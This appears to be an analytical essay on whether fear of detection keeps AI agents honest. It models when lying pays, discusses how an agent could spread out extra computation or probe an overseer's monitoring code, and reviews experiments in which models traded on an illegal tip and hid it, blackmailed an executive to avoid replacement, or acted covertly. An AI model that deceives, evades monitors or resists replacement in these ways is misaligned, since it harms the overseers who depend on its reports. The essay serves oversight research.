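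| Risk above 90% | cautious security researcher | almost never, even when security caught nothing |

The pattern was the same in all six models. With the middle instructions, models often still exploited the flaw some of the time at detection rates above 0.45, where honesty was the better strategy. Xu and colleagues see this as the fragile honesty that their theorem predicts.

The models may have been obeying their instructions. The overconfident ones were told to ignore failures, so it's not surprising that failures had little effect. The instructions also changed the models' goals as well as their beliefs. The pessimistic models were told that safety was their highest priority, which would be a reason to report the flaw even if there were no risk. A better test would keep the role and the goals the same and change only the number.

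The results for the middle instructions could also have a more ordinary cause. A model that reports honestly for ten rounds can no longer see what happened the last time it tried to exploit the flaw. If it tried again whenever it could see no earlier attempt, it would exploit the flaw about once every eleven rounds, or 9 per cent of the time, even if security caught every attempt. Xu and colleagues' theory assumes an agent that learns from its whole history, which would have stopped trying.

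The experiment also can't show whether any model followed a worst-case rule. The theory treats the models as expected-value maximisers, some with pessimistic beliefs. A pessimistic expected-value maximiser behaves differently from a maximin agent only when the prize is large enough, and the prize was always 100. The researchers called exploiting the flaw deception, but the models could do so without making a false statement to anyone.

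Xu and colleagues nevertheless propose building pessimism into AI systems. A separate component could estimate risks and never report a figure below a set minimum. Developers could include more examples of failure and caution in the training data, or could find the part of a network that represents the chance of detection and stop it from representing low values. A large enough prize would still make an expected-value maximiser lie. An agent that could not believe detection was unlikely would also make a poor security adviser, because it could not accurately tell its overseer where the monitoring was weak. The agent might also learn to correct for risk estimates that were always too high when it made plans.

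### The effort of staying hidden

An agent that cannot find a safe opportunity to lie may try to create one by making its lie harder to detect. The heavier the sanction, the further it has to lower the risk of detection. If a caught lie has a payoff of −1,000,000, an expected-value maximiser will lie only if the probability of detection is below about 0.009 per cent. Getting the probability that low may take so much work that the overseer notices.

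One argument for this compares deception with other tasks that need very high reliability. If a program gives the right answer two times in three, running it repeatedly and taking the most common answer makes the chance of error fall exponentially, so each tenfold reduction takes about the same number of extra runs. The error rate of neural networks has fallen much more slowly, roughly as a power of the computation used, with an exponent below one. If the exponent were one half, a tenfold reduction in the risk of detection would take a hundred times as much computation, and a thousandfold reduction would take a million times as much. An overseer could easily notice the extra computation, and the agent would have less capacity left for its assigned work.

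This argument dates from the time of GPT-4, which still made mistakes when multiplying moderately large numbers. Models have become much more reliable since then, and many now spend more effort on harder questions. But a model that is more reliable at ordinary tasks is not necessarily more reliable at escaping detection. An agent can check a multiplication, but it usually can't check whether its overseer has noticed something, and repeating its reasoning won't reveal a monitoring program it has never heard of.

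The counterargument is that people deceive one another without extraordinary effort. Some go undercover or plot coups, and many work every day beside colleagues they would dismiss if they could, without showing it. They can mostly follow a simple rule, such as being pleasant unless a very unusual chance comes along. They also don't have to be perfect, because much of what they do can be interpreted in several ways. An AI agent may have even more room for error, because an overseer can mistake an odd action for a software bug. People also make themselves more reliable by double-checking important decisions and approaching them from several angles, and an AI agent could do the same.

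The extra effort may not look unusual to an overseer either, because a competent agent has to watch for exceptions in its ordinary work, such as a routine command that would be disastrous on one particular server. If an agent already thinks hard about whether the present case is an exception, the same habit will help it notice when lying is safe.

Extra effort is easier to detect in individual reports than in an agent's average use of computation. If an agent spends a hundred times the usual computation on one report in a thousand, its average use rises by only about 10 per cent, which could pass for a run of difficult jobs. An overseer that records the effort for each report would see the spike at once. It would still have to distinguish lies from honest reports that were hard to write, but it would know which few reports to examine. Unusual effort is therefore a useful clue, although a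 patient agent would probably not provide it often. Like Hume's knave, such an agent can be honest until the overseer makes a mistake, provided it can tell a real mistake from a test.

Investigating the overseer carries a risk of its own. The agent could, for example, read the monitoring program's code before deciding whether to lie. Let *q* be the chance that the overseer catches it doing this and punishes it with −100. An expected-value maximiser might think it equally likely that the program catches every lie or none. If it reads the code without being caught, it can lie when that is safe and be honest when it isn't, so investigating is worth

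0.5 × (100 + 10) × (1 − *q*) − 100*q* = 55 − 155*q*.

This is better than a guaranteed 10 if *q* is below about 0.29. An agent that follows maxmin expected utility assumes that it will find a program that catches every lie. It would then have to be honest anyway, so investigating is worth only 10 − 110*q*, which is below 10 if there is any risk. Savage complained that maximin can make evidence useless, but here this helps the overseer, because the agent has no reason to look for proof that it could escape. The agent is more likely to lose its fear through evidence it did not seek, such as other agents' unpunished lies or a description of the monitoring program in its training data.

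## What experiments on AI systems show

An AI system that lies less when detection becomes more likely may be reasoning from the worst case, but an expected-value maximiser would also lie less. A system that never lies in an experiment may fear exposure, or it may have learned in training to report honestly. Most experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations. One kind of test could, but nobody seems to have tried it on a language model deciding whether to lie.

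### Widening the range without moving the average

The test widens the range of possible detection probabilities while keeping the average fixed. In the running example, a lie is worth 40 on average when the detection probability is 0.3. An expected-value maximiser told only that the probability is between 0 and 0.6 may still estimate 0.3, and so lie as before. An agent that follows maxmin expected utility uses the top of the range, so it becomes honest once the top passes 0.45.

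| What the agent knows about detection | Expected-value maximiser | Maxmin expected utility | Maximin over outcomes | Agent trained never to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.3 | lies | lies | honest | honest |
| Between 0.2 and 0.4 | lies | lies | honest | honest |
| Between 0.1 and 0.5 | lies | honest | honest | honest |
| Between 0 and 0.6 | lies | honest | honest | honest |
| Exactly 0 | lies | lies | lies | honest |

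The average has to be below 0.45, because above that an expected-value maximiser is honest too. The test also cannot distinguish maximin over outcomes from trained honesty unless the agent is sure nobody will check, because a maximin agent that doubts the experimenter's assurance will stay honest, as a trained one would.

A more serious difficulty is that the experimenter controls the stated range but not the agent's estimate. An agent that hears "between 0 and 0.6" may suspect that the true rate is near the top, and would then be honest without any worst-case reasoning. Telling the agent that a lottery will pick the rate, with every rate in the range equally likely, would remove the Knightian uncertainty that the experiment is meant to test, because the agent could work out that the overall probability is exactly 0.3.

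A test based on Ellsberg's urn might avoid this problem. The overseer draws a ball from an urn that holds red and black balls in an unknown mixture. In one version, it checks the agent's report if the ball is red, and in the other, if the ball is black. If a successful lie earns 150, lying is worth 150 − 250*p*, where *p* is the probability of a check, and beats honesty when *p* is below 0.56. An expected-value maximiser must give at least one colour a probability of one half or less, so it lies in at least one version. An agent that follows maxmin expected utility and thinks each colour could have a probability as high as 0.6 values the lie at 0 in both versions, so it is honest in both.

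If the agent knows that the urn holds equal numbers of each colour, the lie is worth 25 and both of these agents tell it. So if an agent lies with the known urn but is honest in both versions with the unknown one, that would be good evidence of worst-case reasoning. The agent must also believe that the experimenter filled the urn before choosing the colour, since otherwise it could reasonably expect a check in both versions.

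### How people respond to a vague risk of being caught

Researchers have tried versions of the fixed-average test on people, mostly in studies of tax and crime. Snow and Warren (2005), in *Ambiguity About Audit Probability, Tax Compliance, and Taxpayer Welfare*, explain why the test can distinguish taxpayers who dislike ambiguity from those who maximise expected utility. Expected utility is linear in the probability of detection, so taxpayers who maximise it don't change their behaviour when the possible probabilities are spread out around the same average. Those who dislike ambiguity act as if an audit were more likely than the average, and evade less.

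Casey and Scholz (1991), in *Beyond Deterrence*, gave 71 students a story about a tax deduction. Without the deduction they would owe $1,000. Most accountants thought it was legal, but the tax authority had begun to disallow it, and anyone who took it and was spot-checked would have to pay more. The story gave the chance of a check as 10, 50 or 90 per cent, and the total payment after a check as $1,200, $2,000 or $2,800. In some versions these figures were precise. In others, the accountant in the story was very unsure and offered a guess only if pressed. The students rated how much they wanted to take the deduction on a nine-point scale.

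When the chance of a check was estimated at 10 per cent, vagueness about it made the deduction less attractive, as it would for a pessimist. When the estimate was 90 per cent, vagueness made the deduction more attractive. Vagueness about the payment likewise put students off when the estimate was low and encouraged them when it was high.

The result at 90 per cent is hard to reconcile with worst-case reasoning. The story said that the tax authority might check anywhere from none to all of these returns, so the worst case in the vague versions was a certain check. With a payment of $2,000, a student who assumed a certain check would expect to lose $1,000 more by taking the deduction than by leaving it out, and vagueness could not have made the deduction more appealing to that student.

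Casey and Scholz explain the pattern with a psychological model by Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth, in which people start from the estimate they hear and, if they don't trust it, adjust it towards the middle of the scale. A sensible expected-value maximiser might do the same. If a student averaged the accountant's guess with 50 per cent, a vague 10 per cent would become 30 per cent and a vague 90 per cent would become 70 per cent. The expected payment after taking the deduction would rise from $200 to $600 in the first case and fall from $1,800 to $1,400 in the second. The experiment therefore probably didn't control the probability that students used in their decisions. A vague estimate of 50 per cent would be a better test, because this kind of adjustment wouldn't change it, while a worst-case reasoner would still become more cautious.

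Later studies of offenders and drivers found a similar reversal. In *Ambiguity and legal compliance*, Barnum and Nagin (2021) showed 1,147 American drivers videos of a car speeding on a motorway, with the circumstances varied at random. The drivers estimated the chance of a ticket and reported how sure they were. Drivers who were less sure were generally less willing to speed, but this effect was weaker when they thought a ticket was likely. Barnum and Nagin also describe a study by Loughran and colleagues (2011) that used data on serious adolescent offenders. In that study, ambiguity was associated with more deterrence when the perceived risk was low and less when it was high, although the data did not measure ambiguity directly.

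Barnum and Nagin suggest that each driver has a highest acceptable risk and a range of estimates around a best guess. In the running example, the highest acceptable risk is 0.45. If the best guess is 0.3, estimates spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.4 never deter the driver, but a quarter of those spread from 0 to 0.6 do. If the best guess is 0.6, estimates from 0.5 to 0.7 always deter the driver, but a quarter of those from 0.3 to 0.9 are low enough to permit speeding. Ambiguity therefore makes a driver who acts on whichever estimate comes to mind less likely to speed when the best guess is low and more likely to speed when it is high, even if the driver never considers the worst case. The study also did not assign drivers their level of confidence, so some other difference between confident and unsure drivers could explain part of the result.

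Other researchers found that ambiguity had little or no effect. According to Barnum and Nagin, Pickett and colleagues (2016) found that the perceived chance of arrest deterred people but ambiguity about it did not. *Ambiguity in criminal punishment* (Salmon and Shniderman, 2019) reports a tax experiment that found at best weak evidence that people avoid ambiguity. Participants responded to changes in a known probability of punishment much as the standard theory predicts, but hardly responded to changes in an ambiguous one.

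*The Framing of Information and Effective Enforcement Mechanisms*, the study closest to the subject of lying, varied what people knew about the fine. It reports that people lied less when a sign did not state the average or actual fine. It suggests that they either disliked the ambiguity or expected higher fines than the actual ones. Only the first explanation would support something like a worst-case rule. The two are also hard to separate for audits outside the laboratory, because people's guesses about the audit rate are often wrong by a factor of ten (Choo, Fonseca and Myles, 2014).

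People also differ in how they respond to ambiguity. Snow and Warren cite an experiment by Einhorn and Hogarth in which the chance of a loss was one in a thousand. About three quarters of the participants avoided ambiguity, 20 per cent were indifferent to it and 5 per cent preferred it. In a similar experiment by Kivi and Shogren, the figures were nearly two thirds, 30 per cent and 9 per cent. An average over such a group describes few of its members. An average over a language model's answers could likewise describe few of them, because the model may answer the same question differently on different runs.

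These findings imply a different policy for overseers than maxmin expected utility does. Casey and Scholz suggest that tax officials should publicise high detection rates clearly and stay vague about low ones. If the average detection rate is fixed, vagueness about the rate never makes an agent that follows maxmin expected utility less honest, so its overseer would have no reason to be precise about a high rate.

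### Language models and unknown odds

Language models also seem to treat known and unknown odds differently. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested whether several models met basic consistency requirements for rational choice. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering met them more often. The researchers then studied the gambling choices of one of these models, the small open model Qwen3-4B, in more detail.

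When given the odds, the model behaved almost exactly like an expected-value maximiser. Such an agent would choose a 10 per cent chance of $100, which is worth $10 on average, over a guaranteed $5. As the amounts and odds changed, the model switched from the safe option to the gamble very close to the point where their expected values were equal. It used the stated probabilities with little distortion.

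The researchers also offered the agent gambles with an equal chance of a gain and a loss, and found little sign that it gave losses more weight than equal gains. This matters because loss aversion can look like fear of exposure. An agent that counted losses double would value a caught lie at −200 and become honest at a detection probability of 0.3 instead of 0.45.

The model behaved differently when the odds were unknown. Offered a choice between a gamble with a known 50 per cent chance of winning and one with unknown odds, it nearly always chose the first. Maxmin expected utility predicts this difference, because an agent that follows it maximises expected value whenever it knows the odds.

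The result is far from showing that the model would fear being caught lying. Ellsberg's puzzle is famous, so the model may have learned the usual human answer from its training data. It may also have suspected that the unknown mixture made it less likely to win, in which case an expected-value maximiser would choose the known odds too. Asking about both colours would help to rule this out. The gambles also offered only gains, and people often respond differently to ambiguity when they may lose something.

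Even a strong preference for a known gamble over an equally valuable unknown one does not show how pessimistic the model is. An agent that thinks the unknown chance of winning lies between 0.49 and 0.51 will choose the known gamble every time, and so will one whose range is 0.4 to 0.6. But in the urn test described above, where a successful lie brings in 150, the first agent would value the lie at 22.5 and tell it, while the second would value it at 0 and be honest. To measure the range, the experimenter would have to lower the known chance of winning until the model no longer preferred it. A model that still chose a known chance of 0.41 would have to think the unknown chance could be lower than that.

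Tak and colleagues also made the model act as if it were afraid. When the prompt gave it a fearful role, even a mildly fearful one, it almost never gambled, however good the odds. Changing the model's internal activity directly had a more moderate effect. The model took fewer risks, but its choices still depended on how much it could win. A prompt can therefore produce choices that resemble maximin by making the model play a cautious character. The *Epistemic Traps* experiment has the same weakness, and it never widened a range while keeping the average fixed.

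### When models think someone is watching

Several experiments have varied a model's apparent risk of being caught. In a 2023 study by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, GPT-4 played a stock trader that received an illegal tip. It often traded on the tip and then hid the reason from its manager. It traded on the tip less often when the apparent risk of being caught was higher.

An expected-value maximiser would do this, and so would an agent following maxmin expected utility, because a higher stated risk usually raises both the average and the worst case. The result counts against maximin over outcomes, because an agent following that rule would never have accepted the risk if it thought refusing to trade was safe. GPT-4 is an old model, so the study is weak evidence of how current systems weigh such risks.

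Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) put models in invented workplaces where harmful actions could protect them from replacement. In one scenario, a model could blackmail an executive. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed the executive far more often if it concluded that the situation was real than if it concluded that it was a test.

Fear of exposure could explain the difference. Let *t* be the probability that the situation is a test, and suppose that testers catch every violation while a real overseer catches one in ten. The total detection probability is then *t* + 0.1(1 − *t*). With the payoffs of the running example, an expected-value maximiser would misbehave only if it thought this was below 0.45, which requires *t* to be below about 0.39. A maximin agent would behave well if there were any chance of a test.

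But the model may also have seen nothing to gain from blackmail in a fictional company. If a successful violation is worth 0 in a test instead of 100, behaving well is the better choice even for a model that doesn't fear punishment. Or the model may have learned in training to behave especially well when a situation looks like a test. The comparison also sorted runs by what the model wrote, so the causation could run the other way. A model already inclined towards blackmail may have been more likely to write that the situation was real.

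In a 2025 study that provides better evidence about causes, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two OpenAI models to reason about rules against covert action, such as secretly breaking instructions or hiding relevant information. Covert actions became much rarer but did not disappear. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. They therefore could not rule out that it caused some of the improvement.

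This makes it unlikely that the trained models were simply following a rule that applied whether or not anyone was watching. But it does not distinguish expected-value reasoning from worst-case reasoning, because greater awareness of a possible test can raise both the average risk and the highest risk that a model considers. Also, blackmail and covert action do not always involve lying.

A version of the fixed-average test would suit these experiments. Researchers could tell a model in one group of runs that exactly 30 per cent of such tasks are tests, and in another that the share is somewhere between none and 60 per cent. With the same one-in-ten chance of detection outside tests, a violation has an expected value of 26 if 30 per cent of the tasks are tests and −28 if 60 per cent are. A model that took 30 per cent as its estimate in both groups and maximised expected value would violate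 the rules in both. A model that followed maxmin expected utility would violate them only when given the exact figure.

### A detector that deters a stronger player

An overseer may have to deter an agent that understands the overseer better than the overseer understands it. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *ℵ-IPOMDP* with two simple programs, a sender and a receiver. In each of 12 rounds, the sender received one unit of money and offered the receiver part of it. They split the money as proposed if the receiver accepted, and neither got anything if it refused.

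The receiver believed that the sender was either making random offers or trying to keep as much as it could. Refusing a low offer from a selfish sender may lead to a better one next time, but refusing a random sender's offers achieves nothing, so the receiver accepts whatever a random sender gives it. The stronger sender could simulate this reasoning. It began with a fairly generous offer, which convinced the receiver that its offers were random, and then offered much less. The receiver never realised that the sender was selfish and pretending to be random.

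Alon and colleagues gave the receiver a detector that did not require understanding the sender's trick. It compared the sender's offers with 200 simulated sequences for each type of sender known to the receiver, and checked whether the receiver had earned roughly what it should have. If no known type fitted, the receiver refused every later offer. Refusing punished both players, but the sender knew about the threat in advance.

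The threat reduced the ratio of the sender's reward to the receiver's by more than 40 per cent, but it did not make the sender honest. A sender willing to accept little for itself kept pretending to be random, but had to make better offers to avoid setting off the detector. A sender that insisted on keeping at least half of the money took part only when the detector was lenient. At the best settings, the receiver earned about twice the 0.1 per round it got from the flexible sender without a detector. With the demanding sender, the punishment often left the receiver worse off than it would have been without a detector, although the sender lost a lot too.

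The sender maximised its expected reward, apart from some random variation in its choices, and could predict when the detector would react, so these results do not depend on worst-case reasoning. If the receiver had kept the detector's settings secret, a sender that followed maxmin expected utility would have had to prepare for the strictest settings it thought possible, but the simulation did not test this. The sender deceived the receiver through its offers rather than false statements, so it did not lie in the sense used here.

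Even at its most lenient settings, the detector misclassified a random sender as another type in almost half of the games, and at strict settings it nearly always did. The receiver's average reward from a random sender fell from 0.5 to about 0.4 per round at lenient settings, and further at strict ones.

False alarms at that rate would badly weaken deterrence in the running example. An overseer that wrongly punished half of all honest reports would have to catch about 73 per cent of lies, instead of 45 per cent, to make honesty the better choice for an expected-value maximiser.

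### How reliable lie detectors are

Developers want a detector that can recognise deception from a model's internal activity or its answers to follow-up questions, without having to catch the model in a false statement. Nobody yet knows how reliable such a detector would be against the most dangerous kinds of deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that testing one requires examples that researchers can confidently label as honest or deceptive, and that suitable examples do not yet exist.

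It is hard to tell why a model said something false. Smith and colleagues compare it to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. One way to find out is to see whether it keeps whining when the owner is clearly sceptical. If it does, it is probably following a habit. The researchers use the term "strategic deception" only for systematic attempts to create a false belief in order to achieve something.

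A model's response to the risk of detection can also help show whether it lies strategically or out of habit. If researchers train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice, it may keep doing so even when Alice can easily check them. A model that lies only when the user cannot check is taking account of what the user might find out. The fixed-average test could therefore help identify strategic lies as well as the rule behind them. Fear of exposure can deter only some false statements, because a model that follows a habit may not consider the risk at all.

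Researchers often get models to deceive by placing them in role-play stories that encourage it, and Smith and colleagues include the trading simulation among their examples. It can then be unclear whether the model intends to mislead someone or understands the prompt as a request to play a dishonest character. Prompts can also change what a model seems to believe. If a prompt wrongly persuades the software-testing agent that all the tests passed, the agent is mistaken rather than dishonest when it reports that they did, even if it gave the correct result in another conversation.

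Wrong labels can make a worse detector look better. If 20 of 100 statements labelled deceptive were really role play, a detector that recognised strategic deception perfectly and ignored role play would flag only 80 of them. A detector that reacted to any dishonest character would flag all 100 and appear more accurate. An overseer that chose the second detector would then falsely accuse models that were writing fiction at a user's request.

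Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these problems. Researchers can look for statements that a model believes are false, whatever its intentions, but they still have to establish what it believes. They can use the model's written reasoning to label examples, which Smith and colleagues consider sound for the models of 2025 but perhaps not for later ones. They can also deliberately train models to deceive, or collect cases from ordinary use. Smith and colleagues think all of these could help but none is enough.

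Even a detector with well-measured error rates might not justify severe punishment. If it caught 90 per cent of lies and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest reports, and one report in a thousand was a lie, only about 8 per cent of its alarms would be correct. An overseer that punished an agent after every alarm would mostly punish honest agents. If it investigated first and confirmed only half of the lies the detector caught, the real detection probability would be 0.45, which is the expected-value maximiser's threshold in the running example.
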